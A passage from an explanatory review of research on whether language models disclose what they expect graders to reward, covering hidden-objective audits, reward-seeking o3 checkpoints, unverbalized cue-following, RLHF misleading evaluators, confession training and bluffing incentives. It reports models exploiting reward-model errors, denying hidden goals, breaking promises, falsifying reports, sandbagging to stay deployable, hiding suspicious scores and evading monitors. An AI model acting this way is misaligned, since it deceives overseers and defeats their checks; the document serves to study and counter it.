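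Experiments on such models can show whether the models conceal their predictions when the grader's verdict is the reward, but these experiments don't test the 2016 claim directly. A direct test would base a model's reward on a careful evaluation whose result the model seldom sees. It would let the model give up some reward to get feedback that takes less human effort, and state its predictions before the human answers. Researchers could then vary how much the predictions improve the human's answers, and check whether the model discloses more when they help more.

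A language model's predictions are also harder to observe than the office robot's "7 out of 10". In RLHF, the reward model is a separate program that the language model can't inspect. The language model can only learn what graders reward from its own training, or from text about how such training works.

### A model taught its graders' mistakes

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a model whose beliefs about graders they knew in advance. They invented a list of 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

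The researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku the list of errors by continuing its training on invented documents, including memos, abstracts and blog posts about a fictional Oxford study. The model had then learned about the errors but exploited them no more than before. The researchers next trained it to exploit 47 of them, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those 47 preferences, but never rewarded it for exploiting the other five.

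The trained model exploited those five as well. One was reward models' supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and the model started adding such verses. It also exploited new preferences described in its prompts. After reading a news article claiming that reward models score code blocks highly, it put one into an answer about solar panels. Articles about the tastes of other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, had less effect. Models trained the same way but without the invented documents showed much less of this behaviour. The model had therefore learned to adapt its answers to whatever it read about reward models, rather than just learning 47 separate habits.

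When asked to explain its behaviour, this model sometimes acknowledged the objective. The researchers then trained it to stop, to make a harder test for auditors. They included in the list of errors a claim that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour. During reinforcement learning, they also used prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. After this training, which penalised disclosure, the model generally denied having any hidden goal. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce concealment, but not that concealment arises without such training.

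The model still revealed a good deal in answer to other questions. When asked, it could describe the Oxford study and list all 52 errors. It also rated its own sycophancy, or tendency to say what others want to hear, at 8.5 out of 10 on average.

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then audited the model.

| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
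| 1 | Model's internals and training data | Internal features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | Internal features and prefilled answers | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers and a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The first two teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts, called features, that are easier to interpret. One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and looked at which features became active. Within 90 minutes, one of these features had led the researcher to the invented documents in the training data.

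To prefill an answer, an auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The third team began replies with what looked like a private reminder not to mention something. The model had been trained to resist such attacks, but 11 percent of its continuations still mentioned RLHF or reward models, and 16 percent described particular behaviours such as adding chocolate to recipes. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when another clue, the recurring name of an invented person, led it to the documents.

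The three successful teams had an advantage that real auditors would probably lack, because their data included documents that stated the errors outright. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search of the data by meaning could have located those documents without looking inside the model. The fourth team, whose position most resembles an ordinary user's, found fewer than 15 percent of the behaviours. It had noticed the 8.5 for sycophancy but couldn't rule out that the developers had trained each odd behaviour separately.

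### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Marks and colleagues deliberately put the objective into their model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar objective that a model had acquired through ordinary training. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

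A model is *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A reward-seeking model is hard to detect because, like an evaluation simulator, it behaves as intended as long as its grader makes no mistakes. Testing for reward-seeking by stating the grader's preference in a prompt can also fail, because the model may disbelieve the statement or recognise the test.

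Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training on invented documents. In one case, the documents describe a world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers double quotation marks in programs, while the company's leadership prefers single ones. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents for each preference. They describe what each authority wants and never show a model acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. A second copy of the same checkpoint trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure is the difference between the copies:

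Gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them

If the first copy uses double quotes in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

The researchers added the second authority after early trials failed with documents that described only one authority's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style described as required by EU law, because it inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law. Giving two authorities opposing preferences rules this out. To check the design, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. The method identified the right authority in most tests, although the model trained to please users still slightly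 favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

Across four o3 checkpoints and 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the opposing authority was users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between those other authorities changed comparatively little. The grader's gap grew clearly on short programming problems, but the results were mixed on some other tasks.

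The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and the leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses this. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
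|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader had little effect on how often the early checkpoint falsified reports, but a large effect on how often the late one did.

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often after reading documents about a grader that rewards completion as it did before reading any documents. After reading documents about a grader that rewards honesty, it kept the promise most of the time. This suggests that, before reading the documents, it already acted as though completion was what counted. It also means that this honesty could disappear if the checkpoint came to believe that nobody was grading honesty.

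In one transcript, which the researchers chose for illustration, the late checkpoint begins by writing a *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works towards its answer. It recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and predicts that the grader will run the tests and mark an unfinished task as failed. It decides to make the promise and then use the tool, which it calls explicit deception. It then does this without telling the user that it has broken the promise. The model does not tell people its prediction about the grader, which appears only in its chain of thought.

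Whether a model conceals something can also depend on its prediction about who might check. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Reading the chain of thought catches only some of this behaviour. In the researchers' tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so in at least 7 percent of transcripts they took such actions without any such reasoning. Some checkpoints also searched for the grading program and read it. According to the evaluation organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*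 (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked.

Training that rewards cheating appears to make models more sensitive to graders. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that they learned to pass by editing the tests. On short programming problems, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the trained version and 2 for the original.

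The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. Results from versions without safety training don't establish how often a released model would break a promise. The method also worked reliably only after extensive refinement of the documents, so a small gap in another model might mean only that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

### Following a hint without mentioning it

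The chain of thought is still an obvious place for a model to disclose what it expects its grader to reward. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin et al., 2025) measured how often models do so when they reward hack, meaning that they earn reward in a way their designers didn't intend. The prompts contained cues to which wrong answer would earn a high reward. One cue, described in an article by Siegel and Turpin, is a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. The model learns to answer A whether or not A is right, and its chain of thought then argues that A is correct without acknowledging that the model is following the cue.

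Some of the models had first gone through *verbalization fine-tuning*, which trains a model to say when a cue is influencing its answer. Others had instead gone through training meant to reduce the influence of such cues. All of them then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded following kinds of cue left out of the earlier training.

| Training before the reinforcement learning | Stated the cue's influence afterwards | Followed a cue without saying so |
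|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 11–12% | 88% |
| To reduce the influence of cues | 1% | 99% |
| To state the influence of cues | 94% | 6% |

The two figures in each row add up to about 100, so all the models must have followed the cue almost every time. They differed in how often they said so. Before any of this training, models acknowledged a cue's influence 8 percent of the time. Verbalization fine-tuning raised the rate to 42 percent, and the reinforcement learning then raised it to 94 percent.

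The cues indicated which answer would earn the reward, so a model had no obvious reason to hide the professor's opinion. The omission by the first two groups therefore looks more like a habit than a response to an incentive. Reinforcement learning did not correct it, because a model could earn the reward by answering A whether or not it mentioned the opinion. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can similarly make recent reasoning models rely more on hints in their prompts without a proportional increase in how often they disclose doing so.

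An alternative is to teach a model not to exploit its grader in the first place. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution whose rules included being honest, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking those rules.

One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. The models with a constitution learned this more slowly than the original model, but by the end they gave harmful answers about as often. In 92 percent of those cases, their reasoning first included an argument that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model's reasoning included such an argument before only 34 percent of its harmful answers. In another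 experiment, the models learned to cheat on coding tasks, and monitoring programs caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with a constitution.

The constitution did have some lasting benefits. For instance, after the training on harmful requests, models with a constitution lied barely more often on a separate honesty test than the original model did. But when a model reasons that it is exempt from its rules, its reasoning misleads the reader about why it answered. Turpin and colleagues' models learned to state an influence and kept doing so when training rewarded them for being influenced. Khursheed and colleagues' models learned rules against the bad behaviour and often produced excuses when training rewarded it anyway. The two groups used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

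### Misled evaluators, and a flaw in the experiment

In an earlier experiment with human judges, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). The judges had three minutes to evaluate an answer, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes to evaluate a program.

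RLHF barely improved the accuracy of the models' work, but it raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup. In one of the two story setups, evaluators accepted 41 percent of wrong answers before the training and 65 percent after it. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by about 18 points. The story model had learned to select or make up evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote less readable code, and partly incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. On the face of it, both models engaged in deceptive inflation.

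In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later traced much of the result to the experiment's design. During training, the software cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88 percent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, their models learned to answer with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

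Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward also rose. They tested only one of the three setups this way and did not repeat the study with human judges. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information is part of a realistic evaluation. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the 2024 figures show how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

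The flaw also limits what the story model could have been concealing. If it never saw the relevant passage, it didn't know that its answer was wrong, and it could have disclosed that it was guessing but not the right answer. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity. The method they used worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own models.

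### Whether models can report what they predict

A language model that discloses no prediction about its grader may be withholding one, or it may be unable to put one into words. The office robot stored its prediction as a number, so it only had to report that number. A language model may have learned from thousands of scores to write in a style that graders like, without being able to describe the style. The difference matters to developers because a better incentive to disclose would not help if the model cannot access its prediction.

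Lack of access can't explain all the silence in these experiments. Marks and colleagues' model could list all 52 errors, and it had sometimes acknowledged its objective until training penalised it for doing so. What it revealed also depended on the role it was playing. When it continued a text that described the assistant from the outside, 11.4 percent of its continuations gave away crucial information about the errors. In simulated conversations about its goals, its replies as the assistant did so 0.2 percent of the time. The same network produced both, so the information was available to it. (Some of the difference may come from the model simply repeating its training documents, since it mentioned the errors in 2.4 percent of texts that it wrote with no prompt at all.)

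This model had an unusual advantage, however, because its training data described the errors explicitly. Marks and colleagues caution that language models may struggle to express something their training data never states. Models may more often learn a preference only from scores, and such a preference could be much harder for them to report.

A model can also know what a grader likes without knowing whether this affected a particular answer. The office robot might know that the manager likes shiny floors but be unable to tell whether that was why it mopped before emptying the bins. Similarly, a model that follows the Stanford professor has the professor's opinion in its prompt, but may be unable to tell whether that opinion affected its answer.

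Turpin and colleagues' 94 percent figure shows that a model can learn to say that a cue influenced its answer, but the figure alone doesn't show that the model detects this influence. By the end of training, the cue decided nearly every answer, so a model that claimed to be influenced whenever it saw a cue would almost always have been right. A stricter test would include questions that the model answers the same way with and without the cue, and check whether it claims to be influenced only when the cue changes its answer.

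Evidence from models' internal activity shows that information about graders can affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't state it. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic. A program that monitors internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. These examples don't establish whether the models could have reported this information, because information that affects a model's actions may still be unavailable when it describes itself.

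Lack of access is therefore a poor explanation for a model's failure to disclose a prediction that appears in its own reasoning, as one did before the o3 checkpoint broke its promise. It remains a plausible explanation for preferences that a model has learned only from scores. It is also plausible for the more exact disclosure that would help a user most, which is a預測 verdict and how likely it is, since a model can know that graders like chocolate in recipes without knowing what score its lasagne recipe will get. Developers can investigate whether a model lacks access by rewarding accurate self-reports separately from the task, as in confession training. If the model already has the information, a little of this training should be enough for it to report it. Otherwise, the model would first have to learn to predict its own behaviour.

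## Training models to report on themselves

A *self-report* is a separate output in which a model states what it did, what it was unsure of and where it fell short. Developers can reward it independently of the work it describes. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one such method, which OpenAI tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, which was then one of the company's most capable models.

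### A second output with its own reward

Confession training works as follows:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual graders score the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and so on.
2. A system message, meaning an instruction from the developer and not the user, asks for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and lists any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.
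4. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties.

The report's score affects only how the model learns to write reports, and nothing the model admits can change its reward for the main answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where a model turns itself in, collects a reward for doing so, and keeps whatever it gained from misbehaving.

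The office robot that earned a point for the manager's approval hid bad news because disclosing it would have cut the chance of approval from 30 percent to 5 percent. If an auditor asks the robot for a report after the manager's verdict, the robot earns an average of 0.9 points for an honest report and 0.5 for a false denial.

| What the robot does with a bad plan | From the manager | From the auditor | Total |
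|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the manager and reports honestly | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Hides it and denies it | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Hides it and then confesses | 0.30 | 0.9 | 1.20 |

The robot gets the most reward by misleading the manager and confessing to the auditor. OpenAI acknowledges this limit and describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it. The reward for answers must also stay separate from confessions. If developers began to penalise answers because of what the model had confessed, admitting a fault would lower its reward again.

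The same network produces both the main answers and the confessions, so training on confessions could in principle make the main answers worse, even though the two are rewarded separately. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model generates its answers.

### Why the truth might be easier to tell

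The judge usually doesn't know whether the model broke a rule. If the developers knew, they could penalise the violation directly. The judge instead rewards a structured account backed by evidence. OpenAI assumes that a true account is generally easier to produce than a coherent false one.

Barak and colleagues put numbers on this. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50 percent chance of passing by exploiting the grader. It earns more by exploiting the grader. Now suppose the judge of confessions is just as gullible and believes a false denial half the time. The model still earns more by confessing, provided that

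P(judge accepts an honest admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

With the second probability at 50 percent, the first only has to be higher. A model that cheated can point to the line of code where it did so, and the judge can check one line more easily than a whole program.

OpenAI tested the idea by training a model with a weak judge that scored both its answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. In its confession, it reported that it had not kept to the word counts and that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words. During training, the judge caught a shrinking share of the answers that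 broke the rule, while the share of failures that the model confessed rose to nearly 100 percent.

This is the best evidence for the method, because the judge's weakness corrupted only one of the two outputs. But a wrong word count is easy to confirm once somebody points it out. A comparison run with the same weak judge but no reward for confessions would show how much of the improvement came from confession training.

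A commenter on a copy of Barak and colleagues' post doubted that the argument extends to faults that people would struggle to notice. A model asked about such a fault may act as an evaluation simulator and report that everything is fine. Checking that report is as hard as checking the original work. The impossibility theorem also applies to a judge of confessions.

Another commenter replied that a language model's earlier training has already given it many ways of answering, including an honest one, and that confession training may only need to strengthen that one. Some wrong marks would then do little harm. The other side answered that this holds only if the marks are wrong at random. That is correct about the incentive, but whether training produces the simulator in practice also depends on how strong the honest habit is at the start, which neither side had measured.

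### What the model admitted

Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so a model that misbehaved in 6 percent of a test's cases and never admitted it would score only 6 percent on that test.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about the research, gives more detail. The tests covered following instructions, resisting attempts to get around the model's rules, giving accurate answers, and an impossible task, which was to write a script that took essentially no time to run. In 11 of the 12 tests, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour. Five of them measured hallucination, in which a model makes something up:

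| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The four shares add up to only 95.3 percent, so anything calculated from them is approximate. The model reported about 93 percent of its hallucinations. It also reported a hallucination in about a fifth of the answers that contained none, so a user who discarded every answer with a reported hallucination would lose some good ones.

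Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. A separate model sorted each confession into one of five categories, from a clear admission that the bad behaviour had broken an instruction to a claim that the behaviour never happened. Training changed little in cases where the model had behaved well. In cases where it had misbehaved, the untrained model often said it was unsure whether the bad behaviour had occurred. After training, it was much more likely to admit that it had failed an objective.

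Results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The prompt told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit. It therefore left out its prediction that a higher score would prevent deployment, which is what a developer would most want to know.

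According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise that it had made a mistake. This is good news about the model's incentives, since in those cases it wasn't covering anything up. But an honest report can still leave users unaware of a mistake the model doesn't recognise. A robot that is wrongly sure nobody wanted the papers will report that it cleaned the cupboard as instructed, and the auditor will learn nothing about its most serious mistake.

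Barak and colleagues note that the fixed format can also leave things out, because a model may honestly answer everything the form asks and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A free-form chain of thought may reveal it. They also gave a monitoring program the confession, either alongside the chain of thought or instead of it. In several of these tests, the program had to judge whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer. In many cases it did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, although in some it did better. One advantage of confessions is that they still worked when the model answered without any chain of thought.

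### Doubts without probabilities

The list of uncertainties is the part of a confession that comes closest to stating a plausibility. A model might write that it was unsure whether "recent" meant the last year or the last month, or that it could not verify a date. The judge gives credit for covering such doubts, so the model has an incentive to mention them.

The model has much less incentive to say how serious its doubts are than to list them. A doubt that makes the answer 2 percent less likely to be right and one that makes it 40 percent less likely can look the same on the list. If the judge rewards coverage alone, the model may also gain by adding trivial doubts, and the user then has to work out which ones matter. In their evaluation, Barak and colleagues treated mentioning a fault only under "uncertainties and conflicts" as weaker than admitting that the model had failed an objective.

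Developers could ask the model for the probability that its answer met each objective and score that probability with the Brier rule. This requires knowing whether the answer met the objective, but confession training is designed for tasks where nobody has established that. If developers used the judge's verdict instead, they would reward the model for predicting the verdict.

The chef's letter shows a similar gap. The model reported that it had missed the word counts, which is close to predicting how a careful reader would mark the letter. Its grader was likely to mark it quite differently, because the numbers in brackets fooled the grader. A fuller disclosure would have included both predictions and said that the numbers were there to impress the grader.

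A confession also comes too late to help the model choose its answer, so the model gains only the reward for confessing. The user can still benefit, for instance by checking a date before relying on it.

### Learning to admit small mistakes

Confession training relies on reinforcement learning. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) used a much simpler method, training GPT-4.1 on examples of admissions. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In every example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies truthfully. The researchers trained the model on the false answers as well as the replies, which made it less accurate on such questions but meant that the mistakes it learned to admit were its own.

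In the tests, which were very different from this, the model acted as an assistant over 20 to 150 turns. Its system message contained a secret objective and strict instructions to keep it confidential. In one task, the model had to book flights only on American Airlines, even though they were far more expensive. In another, it had to share a user's location with an outside email address indefinitely. Other runs had no secret objective. Afterwards, an interrogator asked the model to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals and a statement that it didn't.

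Li and colleagues report the results as an F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives that the model admits (recall) with the share of its admissions that are true (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original model always denied having a secret objective, so its F1 score was 0. The trained model scored 0.98 and falsely admitted to a secret objective in at most 1 percent of the runs where it had none. Follow-up questions recovered 28 to 100 percent of the details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original. The trained model still admitted its objective honestly when the researchers gave it an innocent cover story to use if it let something slip.

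Questions about harm worked worst. Some of the objectives, such as booking expensive flights, were not obviously harmful, and Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training had made the model reluctant to call itself harmful or unsafe.

The secret objective was in the prompt, so the original model had access to it and still denied it. Training on 770 short examples was enough to change that. But because the objective was written in the prompt, the result is weak evidence about preferences a model has learned only from scores. The method also reveals what the model was told to do, whether or not the model did it, and the model completed its secret objective in as few as 45 percent of runs on one task.

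OpenAI researchers Lee, Chen and Korbak have since applied the general idea to AI agents, training them to flag their own covert misbehaviour (*Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, 2026).

### More honest or more thorough

A model may confess more often after training without having become more honest. If it already told the truth when asked about its faults, the training had no lies to correct. Training can still make its reports more complete or teach it to connect a fault to the instruction that was broken. These improvements are useful, but they don't show that a model with a reason to lie would report honestly.

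Li and colleagues' result shows a change in honesty, because their original model lied in the same tests. OpenAI's results are harder to interpret. Its tests were designed to elicit misbehaviour in the model's main answer, which is different from eliciting lies about that misbehaviour afterwards. In the largest change that Barak and colleagues found, the model went from expressing uncertainty about the bad behaviour to calling it a failure. A model could make that change just by checking its work more carefully. A more informative experiment would start with a model that lies in its confessions and test whether the training stops the lying.

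OpenAI also has the more ambitious hope of creating a mode in which the model aims only at honesty, even when its main answer is deceptive. The special request and format are supposed to set this mode apart. Researchers could test whether they do by asking the model the same questions in an ordinary follow-up from the user. If it answered just as honestly, the training would have made the model more candid in general, and the special mode would add nothing.

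A request for a confession also signals to the model that honesty is now being graded. A reward-seeking model, like the late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested, might confess very reliably, but only while it expected someone to grade the confession.

### When nothing rewards the admission

OpenAI trained confessions with relatively little computation and data, and doesn't know whether they will stay honest as the training grows. Barak and colleagues want to add confessions to all of the company's reinforcement learning, so that confession training grows with it. They can do this because the judge doesn't need correct answers to compare the confessions with.

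Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied how heavy training on a task affects admissions of failure that the training doesn't reward. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to say so when it failed at an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained 20 copies of it by the same procedure, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles and admitted between 26 and 90 percent of their failures.

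On average, the training reduced the admission rate only slightly, from 68 to 63 percent. Ten of the models admitted more failures than the model they started from, and ten admitted fewer. The task reward gave them no clear incentive to admit or conceal failures, and their admission rates drifted. When Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly altered the rounding, the rate ranged from 19 to 85 percent across six runs.

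The use of a harmless phrase drifted in the same way. Models that had learned to say "Thanks for the question" without a rule for when to say it later used it anywhere from 0 to 90 percent of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to say it, 19 out of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Tying a statement to a specific cue therefore seems to prevent drift, and a standing request for a confession is such a cue.

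Feng and colleagues also tried penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on the puzzles it failed. This cut the spread in admissions by about half, but the model also solved fewer puzzles. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the spread fell by about two thirds and performance rose slightly. Rewarding admissions directly also worked in their experiments on code, but only while the model still made some. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a statement the model never produces, so developers who want admissions should start rewarding them before the model stops making them.

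These experiments show that one successful training run is weak evidence of how the next will turn out. A developer who trained the arithmetic model once could have got a model that admitted nine in ten of its failures or one that admitted a quarter. However, the experiments didn't include confession training, and small trials with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, didn't show such a large spread.

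### When bluffing pays

Feng and colleagues' reward did not take honesty into account, but a reward can actively favour a false claim. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) begins with a model that must say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can try. Tests can't confirm the answer "correct", because a program that passes them may still have faults. If the reward is based on tests, the model is therefore rewarded for wrongly answering "correct" whenever the tests miss a program's fault.

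Most of their experiments use logic puzzles with the same structure. The model receives some facts and rules and has to say whether a conclusion follows. If it says no, it must list everything that does follow, and it earns r if the checker accepts the list. If it says yes, it earns b even without a valid proof. Suppose the right answer is no. The bluff earns b for certain, while the honest answer earns r with probability p, the model's success rate at producing a valid list. Honesty is the better choice if

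p × r / b > 1

One of their models had a success rate of 0.77 before reinforcement learning. For that model, r has to be more than 1 / 0.77 = 1.30 times b. If the reward is 1 for a bluff (b) and 1.2 for a checked list (r), the average reward for an honest answer is only 0.92, and the model learns to bluff. If r is 1.4, the average rises to 1.08, and the model should stay honest.

This small difference steadily pushes the model toward bluffing, because the training algorithm samples several answers to the same puzzle and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a checked list gets a reward of 1.2 and a group of eight contains six honest attempts and two bluffs, the average is (6 × 0.924 + 2 × 1) / 8 = 0.943. Each bluff is 0.057 above the average and each honest attempt is 0.019 below it, so the next group will probably contain more bluffs.

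This comparison leaves out the puzzles where "yes" is the right answer. Practising on them teaches the model to say yes, and some of that carries over to the puzzles where yes is a bluff. The full condition for a training step to make the model more honest is approximately

p × r / b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b)

Here W_t measures how undecided the model still is on puzzles where yes is a bluff, and W_o does the same for puzzles where yes is right. c is what the model loses by wrongly saying no on the second kind, and s measures how much learning on one kind affects the other. Strictly, p here is an average that gives more weight to puzzles on which the model is undecided. If κ were 0.5, the model with the 0.77 success rate would need r to be 1.5 / 0.77 = 1.95 times b. In practice κ starts high and falls towards zero as the model settles on yes wherever yes is right.

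The runs with this model followed the simple condition closely. A run counts as collapsed if the model ends up giving the honest answer on at most 20 percent of the puzzles where bluffing is possible, and as surviving if it does so on at least 60 percent.

| 0.77 × r / b | r if the bluff pays 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.04 | All runs collapsed |
| 0.93 | 1.21 | One of two survived |
| 0.95 | 1.23 | All four fell to between 6 and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68 and 85% |
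| 1.07 | 1.39 | Both dipped slightly, then recovered to at least 94% |
| 3.00 | 3.90 | Stayed at 97% or above |

No run above 1 collapsed in any of the seven settings that Bottman and Oblomkov tried. The early dip at 1.07 is the effect of κ. Runs slightly below 1 can survive because practice raises the success rate, here from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brings the ratio above 1 if the model is still making honest attempts by then. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that paid for "no" 77 percent of the time, whether or not the list was valid. The expected payment was the same at the start, but the model gained nothing by getting better. In nine matched pairs of runs below 1, five of the runs with the checker survived, and all nine with the lottery collapsed.

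Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that, in the programming task, rewarding honesty at a ratio above about 2.2 would teach the model to report bugs that don't exist. They tested two models at ratios below and above this ceiling. At a ratio of 2, both still recognised nearly 80 percent of the correct programs, but at 3 they recognised only 45 and 52 percent. They recommend keeping the ratio between the threshold and the ceiling. They also suggest starting with a large reward for honesty and reducing it once the success rate has risen. A model trained this way on harder puzzles ended up 78 to 82 percent honest, compared with 20 to 47 percent for the untrained model at the same reward.

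The same arithmetic applies to a model that can answer "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right 70.1 percent of the time scores higher on average by answering if λ is below 0.701 / 0.299 = 2.34. When λ was well above that, training on school maths taught a model to say "I don't know" even to problems it could solve. A harsh penalty for mistakes can therefore make a model understate what it knows as readily as a generous reward for bluffs makes it overconfident.

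A model that has learned to bluff may still represent the correct answer internally. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier to detect from the model's internal activity whether a puzzle's conclusion followed. In the ten collapsed models they checked, the same classifier still ranked puzzles whose conclusion followed above those whose conclusion did not in 92 to 99 percent of comparisons. Training on the reward had taught these models not to report information that was still in the network.

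The models are all small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and were trained for at most 200 steps. The tasks were one set each of artificial puzzles and short programs, plus school maths. Many of the results near the threshold, and all of those on code, are based on a single run each. The formula gives only the direction of each step, and the researchers have not tested it on larger models or open-ended work.

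If the condition carries over to confessions, "I followed the instructions" would be the unchecked claim and an admission with evidence would be the checked one. Suppose the judge accepts 90 percent of false denials, because the faults are hard to find, and the model can prove a real fault 77 percent of the time. With equal rewards, the model would learn to deny its faults. An admission would have to earn at least 0.90 / 0.77 = 1.17 times the reward for a denial, and more than that early in training if most answers did follow the instructions. But raising the reward for admissions also strengthens the incentive to confess to faults that never happened, which OpenAI's model already did in about a fifth of its answers without hallucinations.
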